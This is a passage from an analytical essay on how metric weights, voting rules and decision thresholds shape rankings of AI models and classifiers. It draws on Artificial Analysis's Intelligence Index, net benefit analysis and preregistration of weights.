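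Gordienko and colleagues checked 3,486 settings, each a combination of a set of models and a set of three to six metrics. The metrics' rankings were single-peaked on all 57 subjects in 1,426 of them, or 41%. The kind of metric made a large difference:

| Metrics in the setting | Settings | Single-peaked on every subject |
|---|---|---|
| Only measures of accuracy | 415 | 411 (99%) |
| At least one measure of efficiency | 3,071 | 1,015 (33%) |

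The condition therefore holds most reliably when the metrics measure nearly the same thing, which is also when the choice of weights matters least. It holds less often when accuracy competes with speed, which is when people need help.

The count of 1,426 also somewhat overstates how many settings have a guarantee, because it includes 451 with four or six metrics, where two models can tie and the theorem doesn't apply. Most sets contained only three to five models, and single-peaked rankings become rarer as models are added. Models with the same score were ordered alphabetically. With random tie-breaking, the share of settings that were single-peaked on every subject fell from 41% to about 30%. On the 80 OpenML datasets from Jansen and colleagues' comparison of seven classifiers, the rankings were never single-peaked.

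But majority voting often works without this condition. It gave a consistent ranking in 94% of the cases from HELM, where each case is one setting on one subject, compared with 67% for random rankings. It also gave one on 40 of the 80 datasets. Arrow's theorem applies to rules that must handle every possible combination of rankings, and Gordienko and colleagues show that an evaluator often doesn't need such a rule. This is a fair answer to the claim that the theorem proves benchmarks can't produce sensible rankings.

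In the human ageing example, majority voting puts GPT-3.5 above GPT-4-1106. GPT-3.5 is 9.4 points less accurate, but it wins because it is 0.09 seconds faster and its answers are on average about a hundredth of a byte shorter. Few users would accept that trade if someone described it to them. The ranking is consistent, and adding another model can't reverse this pair, but that doesn't show that the order is right. The order depends on the assumptions that each metric deserves one vote and that the size of a difference never matters.

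Ignoring the size of differences also makes close results fragile. In about a third of the HELM cases with a consistent ranking on accuracy, time and length, changes of up to 10% in the models' running times could alter the ranking. A busy server could easily cause a change of that size.

When the votes don't produce a full ranking, Gordienko and colleagues suggest first checking whether one model beats all the others, which was true for another 21 of the 80 datasets. If none does, they suggest reporting the smallest group whose members all beat every model outside it. This group was smaller than the full list for 18 of the remaining 19 datasets. To choose within the group, they advise using the priorities of the application, for instance by taking the most accurate model if accuracy is the main objective.

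## How far do current AI model rankings depend on their weights?

Developers and buyers often compare language models by the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that runs its own tests of AI models. The index is a weighted arithmetic mean, so anyone with the component scores can recompute it under other weights. Artificial Analysis (2026) launched version 5 on 27 October with nine evaluations in four categories, each with 25% of the weight:

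| Category | Evaluation | Weight | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | 15% | Long business projects with thousands of files |
| | AutomationBench-AA | 5% | Workflows across several business apps |
| | GDP.pdf | 5% | Questions about long professional documents |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | 15% | Changes to real open-source software |
| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 10% | Technical work through a command line |
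| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | 15% | Research tasks through a command line |
| | CritPt v2, hard subset | 10% | Research-level physics problems |
| General | AA-Omniscience | 15% | Factual knowledge (10%) and not making up answers (5%) |
| | HLE-Diamond | 10% | Very hard academic questions |

Eight of the nine produce percentages. AA-Briefcase produces an Elo rating, a number borrowed from chess that rises when a model's work beats other models' work in head-to-head comparisons. Artificial Analysis converts it to a score between 0 and 1:

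score = (Elo − 500) / 2000

Twenty Elo points therefore equal one percentage point on AA-Briefcase, and at a weight of 15%, 133 Elo points add one point to the index. Under the usual Elo formula, a model with a 133-point lead wins about 68% of comparisons. Halving the divisor of 2,000 would have the same effect as doubling the weight. The company freezes each model's rating when the model joins the index, so adding a new model can't change the scores of earlier ones.

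### A lead of one point

At the launch of version 5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 57. Opus led only three of the nine evaluations, Astra led two, and four other models led one each. Any of these six models would rank first if all the weight were on an evaluation it led.

Artificial Analysis gave both models' scores on four evaluations in the announcement:

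| Evaluation | Weight | Opus 5.5 | Astra | Effect on Opus's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 15% | 46 | 42 | +0.6 |
| HLE-Diamond | 10% | 68 | 64 | +0.4 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 15% | 59 | 63 | −0.6 |
| CritPt v2, hard subset | 10% | 61 | 72 | −1.1 |

These four have half the weight, and Opus is 0.7 index points behind on them, so its lead must come from the other five. The CritPt comparison is not quite fair, because Astra's 72 comes from the high setting for reasoning effort, which users can adjust, while the other figures come from the maximum. Opus would be ahead on the four together if Astra scored below 65 on CritPt at maximum effort.

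A complete corner check needs the differences on all nine evaluations, but four are enough to show how small a change in weights can cancel a lead. Opus leads by 4 points on FrontierCode and trails by 4 on Terminal-Bench-Science. Moving a share t of the weight from the first to the second lowers its overall lead by 8t points, so moving 12.5 percentage points cancels a one-point lead. Moving only 6.7 percentage points from FrontierCode to CritPt has the same effect, because the differences on those two evaluations add up to 15 points.

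A change of category weights is easier to interpret. In the scores above, Astra leads the science category by 66.6 to 59.8, so Opus must lead the other three by about 3.6 points on average. Astra comes first if science gets more than about 35% of the weight and the other categories share the rest as before, a weighting that a research laboratory could easily defend.

All these figures are approximate because the published scores are rounded to whole numbers. The true lead could be anywhere from just above 0 to just below 2. A lead of 0.2 would disappear if 2.5 percentage points of weight moved from FrontierCode to Terminal-Bench-Science, while a lead above 1.2 would remain even if all 15 of FrontierCode's points moved. The crossover weight for science could be anywhere between 25% and 42%.

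Chance also matters, because a slightly different set of tasks could reverse the order as easily as slightly different weights. Terminal-Bench-Science has 70 tasks, so a 4-point difference is fewer than three tasks. The 11-point difference on CritPt is between four and five problems out of 40.

Artificial Analysis reports cost separately from the score, so readers have to weigh the two themselves. Opus cost $10.04 per task, Astra cost $6.24, and GPT-6.1 Sol, which placed third with 55 points, cost $1.27. Opus therefore costs $8.77 more per task than Sol for three more points. The effort setting affects the score far more than any of the weight changes above. At low effort, Opus scores 35 and costs $0.98 per task.

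Artificial Analysis moved to version 5.0.1 of its index in November, when it regraded all models on CritPt. *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, from Artificial Analysis, reports that Anthropic's next model took first place that month with 65 points, at $26.54 per task. OpenAI took second place with its GPT-6.2 models (Artificial Analysis, 2026). A seven-point lead is much harder to reverse by changing the weights than a one-point lead. If the leader trailed by 10 points on its worst component, critics would need to control 41% of the weight to reverse a seven-point lead, but only 9% to reverse a one-point lead.

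### New tests, new weights or new models?

Astra's rank had already changed once without any change to the model. In a ZDNet Korea interview with Artificial Analysis co-founder George Cameron, Jang (2026) reports that Astra ranked below Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 on 3 September and rose to second place a day later, when Artificial Analysis introduced version 4.2.

Artificial Analysis's own figures are consistent with this. On 3 September, the blogger Willison (2026) quoted the company's score of 61 for Astra, which was level with its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol, behind Muse Spark and five points behind Claude Fable 5.1. On 4 September, Artificial Analysis (2026) put Astra second to Fable and four points ahead of Sol. The company had already published results for Muse Spark on 2 September and for Astra on 3 September, so new models don't explain the change.

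Version 4.2 changed the tests, the weights and the grading at the same time. It moved 34 percentage points of weight relative to version 4.1, whose weights Artificial Analysis (2026) published in June. Of those, 25 points went to AA-Briefcase and GDP.pdf, which joined the index. The weight of GDPval-AA, a test of office work in 44 occupations, fell from 20% to 10%.

These changes helped Astra. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Astra scored about 45 Elo points below Sol on GDPval-AA and about 90 points above it on AA-Briefcase. If the company rescaled both ratings as it now rescales AA-Briefcase, the two new tests added about 1.1 points to Astra's lead over Sol. The smaller weight on GDPval-AA added about 0.2 points, and a larger weight on AA-Omniscience added about 0.5. The other two points or so must come from the remaining weight changes, the new grading and rounding.

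The next update, version 4.3, is easier to interpret because every weight stayed the same. Artificial Analysis replaced one coding test and one test of business workflows with harder ones. Astra's lead over Sol grew from four points to six, and Astra drew level with Fable at 53. The company pointed out that Fable was ahead on AA-Briefcase and Astra on the two new tests.

Published differences account for nearly all of Astra's six-point lead over Sol in version 4.3:

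| Component | Astra minus Sol | Weight | Index points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-hallucination | 41 points | 5% | 2.1 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 19 points | 10% | 1.9 |
| AA-Briefcase | 90 Elo (4.5 points) | 15% | 0.7 |
| AutomationBench-AA | 8.5 points | 5% | 0.4 |
| Omniscience accuracy | 4 points | 10% | 0.4 |
| GDP.pdf | 4 points | 10% | 0.4 |
| GDPval-AA | −45 Elo (−2.3 points) | 10% | −0.2 |

Non-hallucination contributed three times as much as AA-Briefcase with a third of the weight, because the two models differed so much on it.

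A change of version also moves the whole scale. Claude Opus 5 scored 63 under version 4.1.1, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5 vs GPT-5.6 Terra*, but only 51 under version 4.3.2, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5 vs GPT-5.6 Sol*. The losses of five models show how much of the change they had in common:

| Model | Version 4.1.1 | Version 4.3 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
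| Claude Fable 5.1 | 66 | 53 | −13 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63 | 51 | −12 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61 | 47 | −14 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 61 | 53 | −8 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 57 | 42 | −15 |

Four of the five models lost between 12 and 15 points, mostly because the new tests are harder. Astra lost only 8, and that difference changed the ranking. Scores from different versions are not comparable. The newsletter article *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index* reports that GPT-5.2 led version 4.0 in January with 51 points. Opus 5 also scored 51 in September, but on a much harder set of tests.

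An update one day after a disappointing result for a prominent model invites suspicion that the result prompted it. The company says it had planned the changes for months and held them back to keep the index stable during major launches. The new scores are consistent with both accounts, so outsiders can't use them to decide between the two.

Version 5 raised the same question about open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The gap between the best of them and the overall leader was 3 points in version 4.3 and 12 in version 5, where Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46 to Opus's 58. Four evaluations account for at least 11 of those 12 points:

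| Evaluation | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Opus 5.5 | Contribution to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 34 | 59 | 3.8 |
| HLE-Diamond | 37 | 68 | 3.1 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 28 at most | 46 | 2.7 or more |
| CritPt v2, hard subset | 45 | 61 | 1.6 |

FrontierCode and Terminal-Bench-Science, both new to the index, together contribute more than half of the gap. Without them, and with the other weights in the same ratio, the gap would be about 8 points or less. The wider gap therefore shows that open-weight models do worse on the kinds of work the company added, not that they fell behind by nine points in a few weeks. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Kimi had the highest score of any model.

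The definition of "open-weight" affected the gap even more than the tests did. Kimi's developer had not released the model's weights at the time. The best model that people could already download scored 32, which makes the gap 26 points.

### Knowing the answer and admitting ignorance

AA-Omniscience has 3,000 factual questions, any of which a model may decline to answer. Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly. The hallucination rate is the share of the remaining questions that it answers incorrectly, rather than partially or not at all. In the index, accuracy has a weight of 10% and non-hallucination (1 minus the hallucination rate) has a weight of 5%.

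For Astra and Sol the split didn't matter, because Astra was better on both. Claude Opus 5 and its predecessor, Opus 4.8, are a harder case. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Opus 5 gained 7 points of accuracy, but its hallucination rate rose by 14 points to 50%. The effect on the index is

0.10 × 7 − 0.05 × 14 = 0

so the two changes cancel exactly. The crossover weight for accuracy is two-thirds of the total for AA-Omniscience, which is the share that the company chose. Anyone who cares slightly more about invented answers should prefer the older model on this test.

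Counting answers makes the trade easier to judge. Suppose, for illustration, that Opus 4.8 answered 400 of 1,000 questions correctly:

| | Correct | Wrong | Declined or partial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 400 | 216 | 384 |
| Opus 5 | 470 | 265 | 265 |

Opus 5 gives 70 more correct answers and 49 more wrong ones than Opus 4.8, and the two models tie on the index. The company also publishes a net score for AA-Omniscience, which adds points for correct answers and subtracts them for wrong ones. If each answer counts for one point, Opus 5 wins by 205 to 184. Starting from Opus 4.8's figures, a guess raises the net score if it is more than 50% likely to be right, but it must be more than about 54% likely to be right to raise the index.

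Artificial Analysis offers other weights for particular professions. The Artificial Analysis capability indexes cover six fields, and the balance between knowledge and non-hallucination differs a good deal among them. The last column shows what the changes from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 would do to each index if they were the same in every field:

| Index | Accuracy | Non-hallucination | Effect of the change to Opus 5 |
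|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | 30% | 0% | +2.10 |
| Economics | 30% | 0% | +2.10 |
| Strategy and operations | 25% | 5% | +1.05 |
| Healthcare and medicine | 25% | 10% | +0.35 |
| Legal | 30% | 15% | 0 |
| Finance and accounting | 25% | 15% | −0.35 |

The company bases these weights on how often each capability appears in real tasks in the field. This is a better reason than convention, but frequency is not the same as importance. A lawyer may rarely rely on an invented citation, but doing so even once can lead to a court sanction. The zero weight for engineering is hard to justify by frequency or importance, since engineers also have reason to worry about invented load limits.

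### All-or-nothing scoring

Several components give a task no credit if the model gets one part wrong. On FrontierCode, a software change scores zero if it fails any blocking check, which is a requirement it must meet for the project's maintainers to accept it. On AutomationBench-AA, an agent has objectives to achieve and guardrails, such as records it must leave alone. An agent that achieves nine of ten objectives scores 0.9, but one that achieves all ten and breaks a guardrail scores 0. Both versions of Terminal-Bench require a model to pass every test in a task, and GDP.pdf requires it to meet every criterion.

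Nothing can make up for such a failure within a task, which prevents the compensatory masking that Lonkar described. Masking becomes possible again when the company averages over tasks and evaluations. Gemini 4 Argon had the highest score on AutomationBench-AA, 78%, which adds 3.9 points to its index score. A model that broke a guardrail in every task would get none of those points but could make up for them by scoring 26 points higher on FrontierCode. A buyer who can't tolerate broken guardrails has to look at the AutomationBench-AA score itself, and even that score doesn't separate violations from unfinished work.

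All-or-nothing scoring also magnifies differences between good models. GDP.pdf has 1,275 criteria for 100 tasks, or about 13 per task. A model that meets each criterion independently with probability 0.92 meets every criterion on about 35% of the tasks. At a probability of 0.96, this rises to about 59%, so a gain of 4 percentage points in criteria met raises the score by about 25 points. On AutomationBench-AA, which gives partial credit, Astra scored 68.5% under version 4.3 but achieved every objective without a violation in only 41.6% of the workflows.

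### Estimating the weights from data

The research group Epoch AI takes another approach in the Epoch Capabilities Index, which it launched in 2025. Nobody assigns the weights by hand. Epoch AI assumes that each model m has a single capability C, and that each benchmark b has a difficulty D and a slope a, which measures how sharply scores on it rise with capability. The expected score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

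A computer finds the values of C, D and a that best fit all the known scores. Psychologists have long used the same kind of model, called item response theory, to compare students who sat different exams. Unlike a fixed average, this method can rate an AI model that has results on only some of the benchmarks, and it can keep one scale when harder benchmarks replace easier ones. Artificial Analysis launched its own continuous scale, the Progress Index, with version 5.

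The fitted curve still implies weights. In a least-squares fit with the benchmark values held fixed, a small change in one score moves the estimate of C in proportion to

a × score × (1 − score)

For two benchmarks with the same slope, a point counts about five times as much at a score of 50% as at 95% (0.25 against 0.0475). This makes sense statistically, because it is hard to tell who is best from an exam on which everyone scores near the top. But the weights then depend on the model being evaluated, which was Hand's objection to the area under the ROC curve.

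The fit gives a shallow slope, and so little influence, to a benchmark on which more capable models don't do consistently better. GPT-5.6 Sol ranked high on the Artificial Analysis index with a hallucination rate of 92%, so a measure of hallucination could easily end up with a low weight. The fit doesn't account for how much harm an invented answer does. Epoch AI's choice of benchmarks also acts as a set of weights, as the choice of metrics does in voting. Estimated weights are good for tracking general progress, but they can't replace a buyer's priorities.

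### The Korean selection and the case for one number

South Korea's government runs a competition to develop a national foundation model, a large general-purpose model that others can build on. Jang reports that in the second round, Motif Technologies scored highest of the competing teams on the Intelligence Index, but it trailed in the expert and user evaluations, and the government eliminated it. The index was one metric in a combined score, and the other metrics outweighed it.

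Many people in the industry concluded that a benchmark score alone can't show how useful a model is. Others replied that objective comparison still needs benchmarks, but more realistic ones. The result supports both views and doesn't establish who misjudged Motif. Experts and users may have noticed weaknesses that the index didn't measure, or they may have given too much weight to style and familiarity.

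The dispute was partly about gaming, in which developers train a model to do well on known tests. Jang mentions companies that sell data and training methods for this purpose. Cameron denied that version 4.2 was a response to Motif's elimination, and defended the index by saying that it combines about ten evaluations, so a developer gains little by concentrating on one, and that a growing share of the tests is private. Cameron also said that the company applies the same method to every model, and considers it natural for scores and ranks to change as models' abilities change.

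The defence based on private tests is the most convincing. Evaluations with private questions or answers had 20% of the weight before version 4.2 and have 60% in version 5. Spreading the weight over many tests protects less well when the scores are close. A developer who raises the score on a component with 15% of the weight by 20 points gains three index points, which was the gap between first and third place in October.

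Artificial Analysis describes the index as a "helpful synthesis" that may not apply directly to every use case. It is also confident that no existing metric is more useful for comparing language models. More component scores can't confirm that claim. Testing it would require comparing how well several indexes predict a result that none of them contains, such as how often the models succeed at users' own tasks. The Korean judges supplied a result of that kind, but one competition is too little evidence to rank the indexes.

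## How should weights be set when a choice has to be made?

A team that builds or buys a system eventually has to pick one, but a partial ranking may leave several candidates. In *Machine Learning Yearning*, a guide for engineering teams, Ng (2022) argues on practical grounds for a single number. Developers try dozens of ideas, and many improve a system by only 0.1 percentage points, which nobody would notice by using the product. With one number, the team can sort all the versions and keep the best.

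Ng compares a classifier with 95% precision and 90% recall to one with 98% precision and 85% recall. F1, which weights precision and recall equally, is 92.4% for the first and 91.0% for the second. The second would win if precision had more than about 67% of the weight in the F-measure, and Ng gives no reason for equal weights. Any fixed weight would rank the classifiers just as quickly, so the team may as well choose one that reflects the harm each type of error does.

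### Deriving the weight from consequences

Suppose a doctor has to decide whether to order a biopsy for a patient whose chance of having cancer is p. If the patient has cancer, the biopsy brings a gain G compared with missing the disease. If not, it causes a loss L. As *Decision curve analysis revisited* explains, the biopsy is worthwhile when pG is greater than (1 − p)L, which means that p must be above

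t = L / (L + G)

This threshold t is the probability at which acting becomes worthwhile. It also determines how harmful a false positive is relative to a miss, because L/G = t / (1 − t). At t = 10%, a false positive does one-ninth as much harm as a miss.

The most direct way to use these prices is to add up the harm, which gives the expected cost per object:

expected cost = (FN × G + FP × L) / n

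Here n is the number of objects in the test set. Many medical researchers use net benefit instead, which Vickers and Elkin introduced in *Decision curve analysis* (2006):

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × t / (1 − t)

Net benefit counts true positives and subtracts false positives, weighting each false positive by its harm relative to the benefit of a true positive. For fixed yes-or-no decisions on one test set, it ranks systems in the same order as expected cost. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) compares it to the net profit of a wine importer who buys in euros and sells in dollars, with the threshold probability t determining the exchange rate.

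Classifiers A and B from the first section have the same F1. The table shows the net benefit per 1,000 people of using each classifier and of doing a biopsy on everyone. Doing no biopsies has a net benefit of zero.

| t | False positives as bad as one miss | A | B | Biopsy for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 194 | 272 | 263 |
| 10% | 9 | 194 | 264 | 222 |
| 20% | 4 | 192 | 243 | 125 |
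| 38.5% | 1.6 | 188 | 188 | −138 |
| 50% | 1 | 183 | 132 | −400 |

B finds 85 more cancers than A and raises 136 more false alarms, so the two tie when t / (1 − t) = 85/136, or t = 38.5%. A is better above that threshold and B below it. At the tie, one miss counts as much as 1.6 false positives, which is the weighting F1 implies for this pair.

The last column shows that at t = 10%, A is worse than ordering a biopsy for everyone, because the 105 cancers it misses outweigh the 688 biopsies it avoids. Yet A has a far higher F1 than "everyone".

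Using accuracy sets t at 50%, which treats both errors as equally bad. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three machine-learning conferences in 2024. At two of the conferences, more than half of the papers that evaluated binary classifiers used accuracy. Few of those researchers can have thought that the two errors were equally bad. In one of the paper's examples, the errors are wrongful imprisonment and wrongful release.

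Net benefit assumes that one decision doesn't affect another. But if a hospital has a fixed number of intensive-care beds, admitting one patient may displace another. If every system must select the same number of patients, as Hand and Christen proposed for F1, there is no trade-off between precision and recall, so nobody needs to weight one against the other.

### When positives become rarer

The harm of one missed cancer doesn't depend on how many other people have cancer, so t can stay the same when a clinic starts testing a healthier population. The better classifier may still change, because there are fewer cancers to find and more healthy people to alarm. If A and B keep their recall and false positive rates, the results are:

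| Share of people with cancer | A is better when t is above | Net benefit of A per 1,000, t = 10% | Net benefit of B per 1,000, t = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 38.5% | 194 | 264 |
| 10% | 13.9% | 63 | 72 |
| 1% | 1.5% | 5 | −14 |

At t = 10%, A is better than B when fewer than about 7% of people have cancer. If only 1% have cancer, B is worse than testing nobody, because it gives about 209 false alarms per 1,000 people to find nine cancers.

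Some researchers recommend F1 or the area under the precision–recall curve whenever positives are rare. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, reply that the seriousness of an error depends on the decision being made, not on how rare positives are in the population. A metric that responds to rarity therefore doesn't necessarily account for the seriousness of errors.

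### Finding the threshold

A doctor can often say how many biopsies are acceptable to find one cancer, though few people can name a weight for precision. In an example by Vickers and colleagues, a doctor would do no more than ten biopsies to find one aggressive prostate cancer. This sets the threshold t at 10% and treats missing such a cancer as nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. They consider any threshold above 20% unreasonable for this decision.

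Sometimes evidence about the treatment determines the threshold. Vickers and colleagues give the example of a drug that lowers the risk of a heart attack by a tenth and causes an equally harmful side effect in 1% of patients. For a patient with a 10% risk of a heart attack, the benefit equals the harm, so t is 10%. If the drug lowered the risk by a fifth, t would be 5%.

The calculation can include other drawbacks in the same units. Suppose B required an extra scan, and doctors would scan at most 50 patients to find one cancer if the scan were perfect. Vickers and colleagues would then subtract 1/50, or 20 per 1,000, from B's net benefit. At the original share of positives and t = 10%, B would still lead A by 244 to 194.

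Experts often disagree about t. Van Calster and colleagues discuss ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant and helps surgeons choose between advanced and conservative surgery. Clinicians from several countries gave thresholds from 5% to 40%, which means they would accept between 19 and 1.5 unnecessary operations per cancer. ADNEX had a higher net benefit than operating on everyone or no one throughout that range, so the disagreement didn't affect whether to use it.

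If the answer does change within the range, Flores and colleagues suggest averaging the expected cost over it. If t is equally likely to be anywhere from 5% to 40%, B has a much lower average cost than A. The average doesn't show that A is better above 38.5%, but it is still a better default than the ordinary Brier score, which averages from 0% to 100% and so includes thresholds no clinician would accept.

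ADNEX also shows that net benefit and expected cost treat the cut-off differently. With t at 10%, net benefit assumes that surgeons act on every predicted risk of 10% or more. Researchers who use expected cost usually search for the cut-off with the lowest cost, which was 6% for ADNEX because the model underestimated the risk of cancer. Net benefit therefore suits a model that doctors will use as it stands, and the search suits one whose cut-off they can adjust.

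When Van Calster and colleagues corrected ADNEX's probabilities, its F1 at the 10% cut-off got worse. Before the correction, F1 was 0.82, and at that value a miss carries the same weight as 1.4 false positives. At the surgeons' 10% threshold, a miss carries the same weight as nine, so F1 penalised the extra operations far too heavily. Of the 32 measures that Van Calster and colleagues examined, only F1 failed both of their criteria. Incorrect probabilities can raise it, and it mixes statistical performance with usefulness without properly accounting for how harmful each kind of error is. They limit this verdict to medical decisions in which true negatives are well defined.

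### Whose consequences?

The harm of an error depends on who suffers it. In people search, as Amigó and colleagues pointed out, readers have reason to favour inverse purity, while a company that fears lawsuits has reason to favour purity. Going by average purity and inverse purity, the top-ranked system S1 beats the purer S4 unless purity has more than about 77% of the weight. A reader should choose S1, but a company cautious enough to put more weight than that on purity should choose S4. A compromise at α = 0.5 also selects S1, which is the wrong choice for this company.

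*Utility is in the Eye of the User* (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2020) compares the value of a language system to its users with the value that a leaderboard assigns it. Users gain from any improvement in accuracy, but a leaderboard rewards an improvement only if it changes the ranking. Users also pay for computing power and wait for answers, and most leaderboards at the time counted neither.

The difference affects which systems people build. Suppose a simple model is 81% accurate and the leader, a much larger model, is 92% accurate. Many users might want a small model that is 85% accurate, but a developer who builds one gets no credit on the leaderboard. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky acknowledge that developers built cheaper models anyway because users wanted them, so the leaderboard was only one incentive among several.

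They conclude that no single ranking can satisfy everyone. They want leaderboards to require figures on size, speed and energy use, and to let users set their own weights and exclude models that don't meet their needs. For a group with similar needs, an evaluator could estimate the weights by asking, for example, what people would pay to cut waiting time from 200 to 100 milliseconds. The evaluator could also infer the weights from the models people already use, but this is less reliable because usage figures are often private and people may choose a model without knowing the alternatives.

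Users who agree on the weights also need to agree on the formula. Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues (2022), in *VOTE'N'RANK*, compared seven language models with weights of 0.4 on performance, 0.3 on efficiency and 0.3 on fairness. DeBERTa had the best average performance but used the most computing resources, and it lost first place under these weights. DistilBERT won when they applied a weighted Borda count to all the metrics at once, but ALBERT won when they first ranked the models within each of the three groups of metrics and then combined those rankings.

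### Limits instead of weights

A weighted average can reward a system that fails completely on a critical metric, so many evaluators set a limit on that metric and rank only the systems that meet it. Ng recommends this for metrics that are awkward to add together, such as accuracy and running time:

| Classifier | Accuracy | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| First | 90% | 80 ms |
| Second | 92% | 95 ms |
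| Third | 95% | 1,500 ms |

If users will accept anything up to 100 milliseconds, the third classifier is too slow, and the second is the more accurate of the other two. With several metrics, Ng would set limits on all but one and optimise the remaining one. For example, a voice assistant could be tuned to miss as few commands as possible while activating by mistake at most once every 24 hours.

One objection is that a limit is as arbitrary as a weight and makes tiny differences decisive. If Ng's limit were 90 milliseconds, the first classifier would win because the second, though two points more accurate, would miss the limit by five milliseconds. A classifier also gets no credit for doing better than the limit requires.

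Van Calster and colleagues object more specifically to rules such as "at least 90% sensitivity", where sensitivity is another name for recall. Such a rule ignores how many false alarms come with the extra recall. It would reject A and accept B in every population, including the one where 1% of people have cancer and t is 10%, even though A is useful there and B is harmful.

The best argument for limits is that people can state and justify them before the comparison. This works well when something outside the evaluation changes at the limit, such as a legal requirement or the number of alarms that staff can check in a day. For a trade-off between misses and false alarms, where harm rises steadily with each error, weighting each type of error seems better than setting a limit. Evaluators can make any limit less abrupt by reporting how far each system is from it and whether the winner changes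 under slightly different limits.

Chance matters near a limit too. Lonkar proposes that a system for reading financial documents should pass only if the upper confidence bound on its error rate is below the limit. If it makes no errors in n independent cases, the 95% upper bound is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With 300 cases and no errors, the upper bound on the error rate is still about 1%. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 2,995 cases without an error, and more if many of the invoices come from the same supplier and share a layout.

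If no system passes, Lonkar would keep people in the process and leave the limit where it is. Suppose an error costs $500, a human check costs $5, and 0.5% of checked entries are still wrong. Checking an entry then pays off when its chance of being correct is below

1 − 0.005 − 5/500 = 98.5%

The same reasoning about consequences therefore determines which entries need a check.

### Why the weight should come before the results

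When neither of two systems dominates the other, each comes out ahead under some choice of weights. A developer who has seen the results can therefore pick weights that favour their own system and justify them afterwards. For each entry on the SuperGLUE benchmark, Rofin and colleagues looked for task weights that would keep it from losing to any other entry in a weighted majority vote. They found such weights for 10 of the 22 entries. The model T5, for example, is undefeated when two of the tasks get half the weight each and the rest get none.

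*Over-optimism in benchmark studies and the multiplicity of design and analysis options* (2021) reanalyses an earlier benchmark study under a wider set of choices, varying the datasets, the metric, the treatment of missing results and the way of combining results into a ranking. Almost any method could rank best or worst under some combination of these choices. The metric and the datasets made the most difference, and the way of combining results usually made less. Fixing only the weights would therefore leave a developer with a lot of freedom to influence the ranking.

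Medical researchers limit this freedom by publishing a protocol before they collect data, and Van Calster and colleagues recommend the same for evaluations of predictive models. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends that the protocol also list the planned robustness checks and the comparisons that will share a correction for multiple testing. For a comparison of systems, the protocol should also include the range of weights.

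A registered protocol is less convincing when the systems and test cases are already public, because the developer may have tried several sets of weights before registering one. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) raises this problem for research that uses language models, since anyone can rerun a released model as often as they like. It proposes registering the analysis for the next model. An evaluator could likewise fix the weights now and apply them to systems or test cases that don't exist yet.

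A team can reasonably change its metric during development, while it is still learning what matters to its users. Ng advises choosing a metric within a week and changing it as soon as it ranks systems wrongly. In one of his examples, the more accurate of two cat-picture classifiers lets some pornographic images through, so the team should penalise those images heavily. This advice doesn't justify changing the metric in the final comparison. A team that discovers a problem at that stage should report the result under the original metric, then test the new one on fresh data.

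Fixing a weight in advance prevents the results from influencing the choice, but it doesn't make the weight good, so readers still need to know the reason for the weight.

### What to report

A report of a comparison should contain:

- every metric for every system, with the counts of each kind of error where possible;
- the weights or the threshold t, the formula, the reason for them and when the evaluator chose them;
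- the crossover weight or, with three or more metrics, the nearest tie;
- the range of weights, and of test conditions such as the share of positives, over which the same system wins;
- the sampling error of the lead.

The last item is controversial for net benefit. Vickers and colleagues argue that someone who has to choose should take the option with the higher expected value, whether or not the difference is significant. If one bus route takes 30 minutes on average and another takes 35, a person in a hurry should take the first, even if the difference could be due to chance. This holds for a buyer who must decide today and faces equal costs either way. A developer who claims an improvement must meet a higher standard, and a buyer who could wait for more data needs to know how uncertain the lead is.

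For A and B, suppose a clinic's doctors set t at 10% before the test and considered anything from 5% to 20% reasonable. Suppose also that B selects everyone A selects, as it would if the two were one classifier at different settings. The report could then read as follows:

On 1,000 patients, 300 of whom had cancer, A had a precision of 0.942 and a recall of 0.650, with 12 false positives and 105 missed cancers. B had a precision of 0.654 and a recall of 0.933, with 148 false positives and 20 missed cancers. The doctors consider a missed cancer as bad as nine unnecessary biopsies. With that weighting, B's net benefit is higher than A's by 70 true positives per 1,000 patients (95% interval 52 to 88). The two tie at t = 38.5% (interval about 32% to 45%), so B has the higher net benefit throughout the doctors' range. The same is true in any clinic where more than about 15% of patients have cancer,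 provided recall and false positive rates stay the same.
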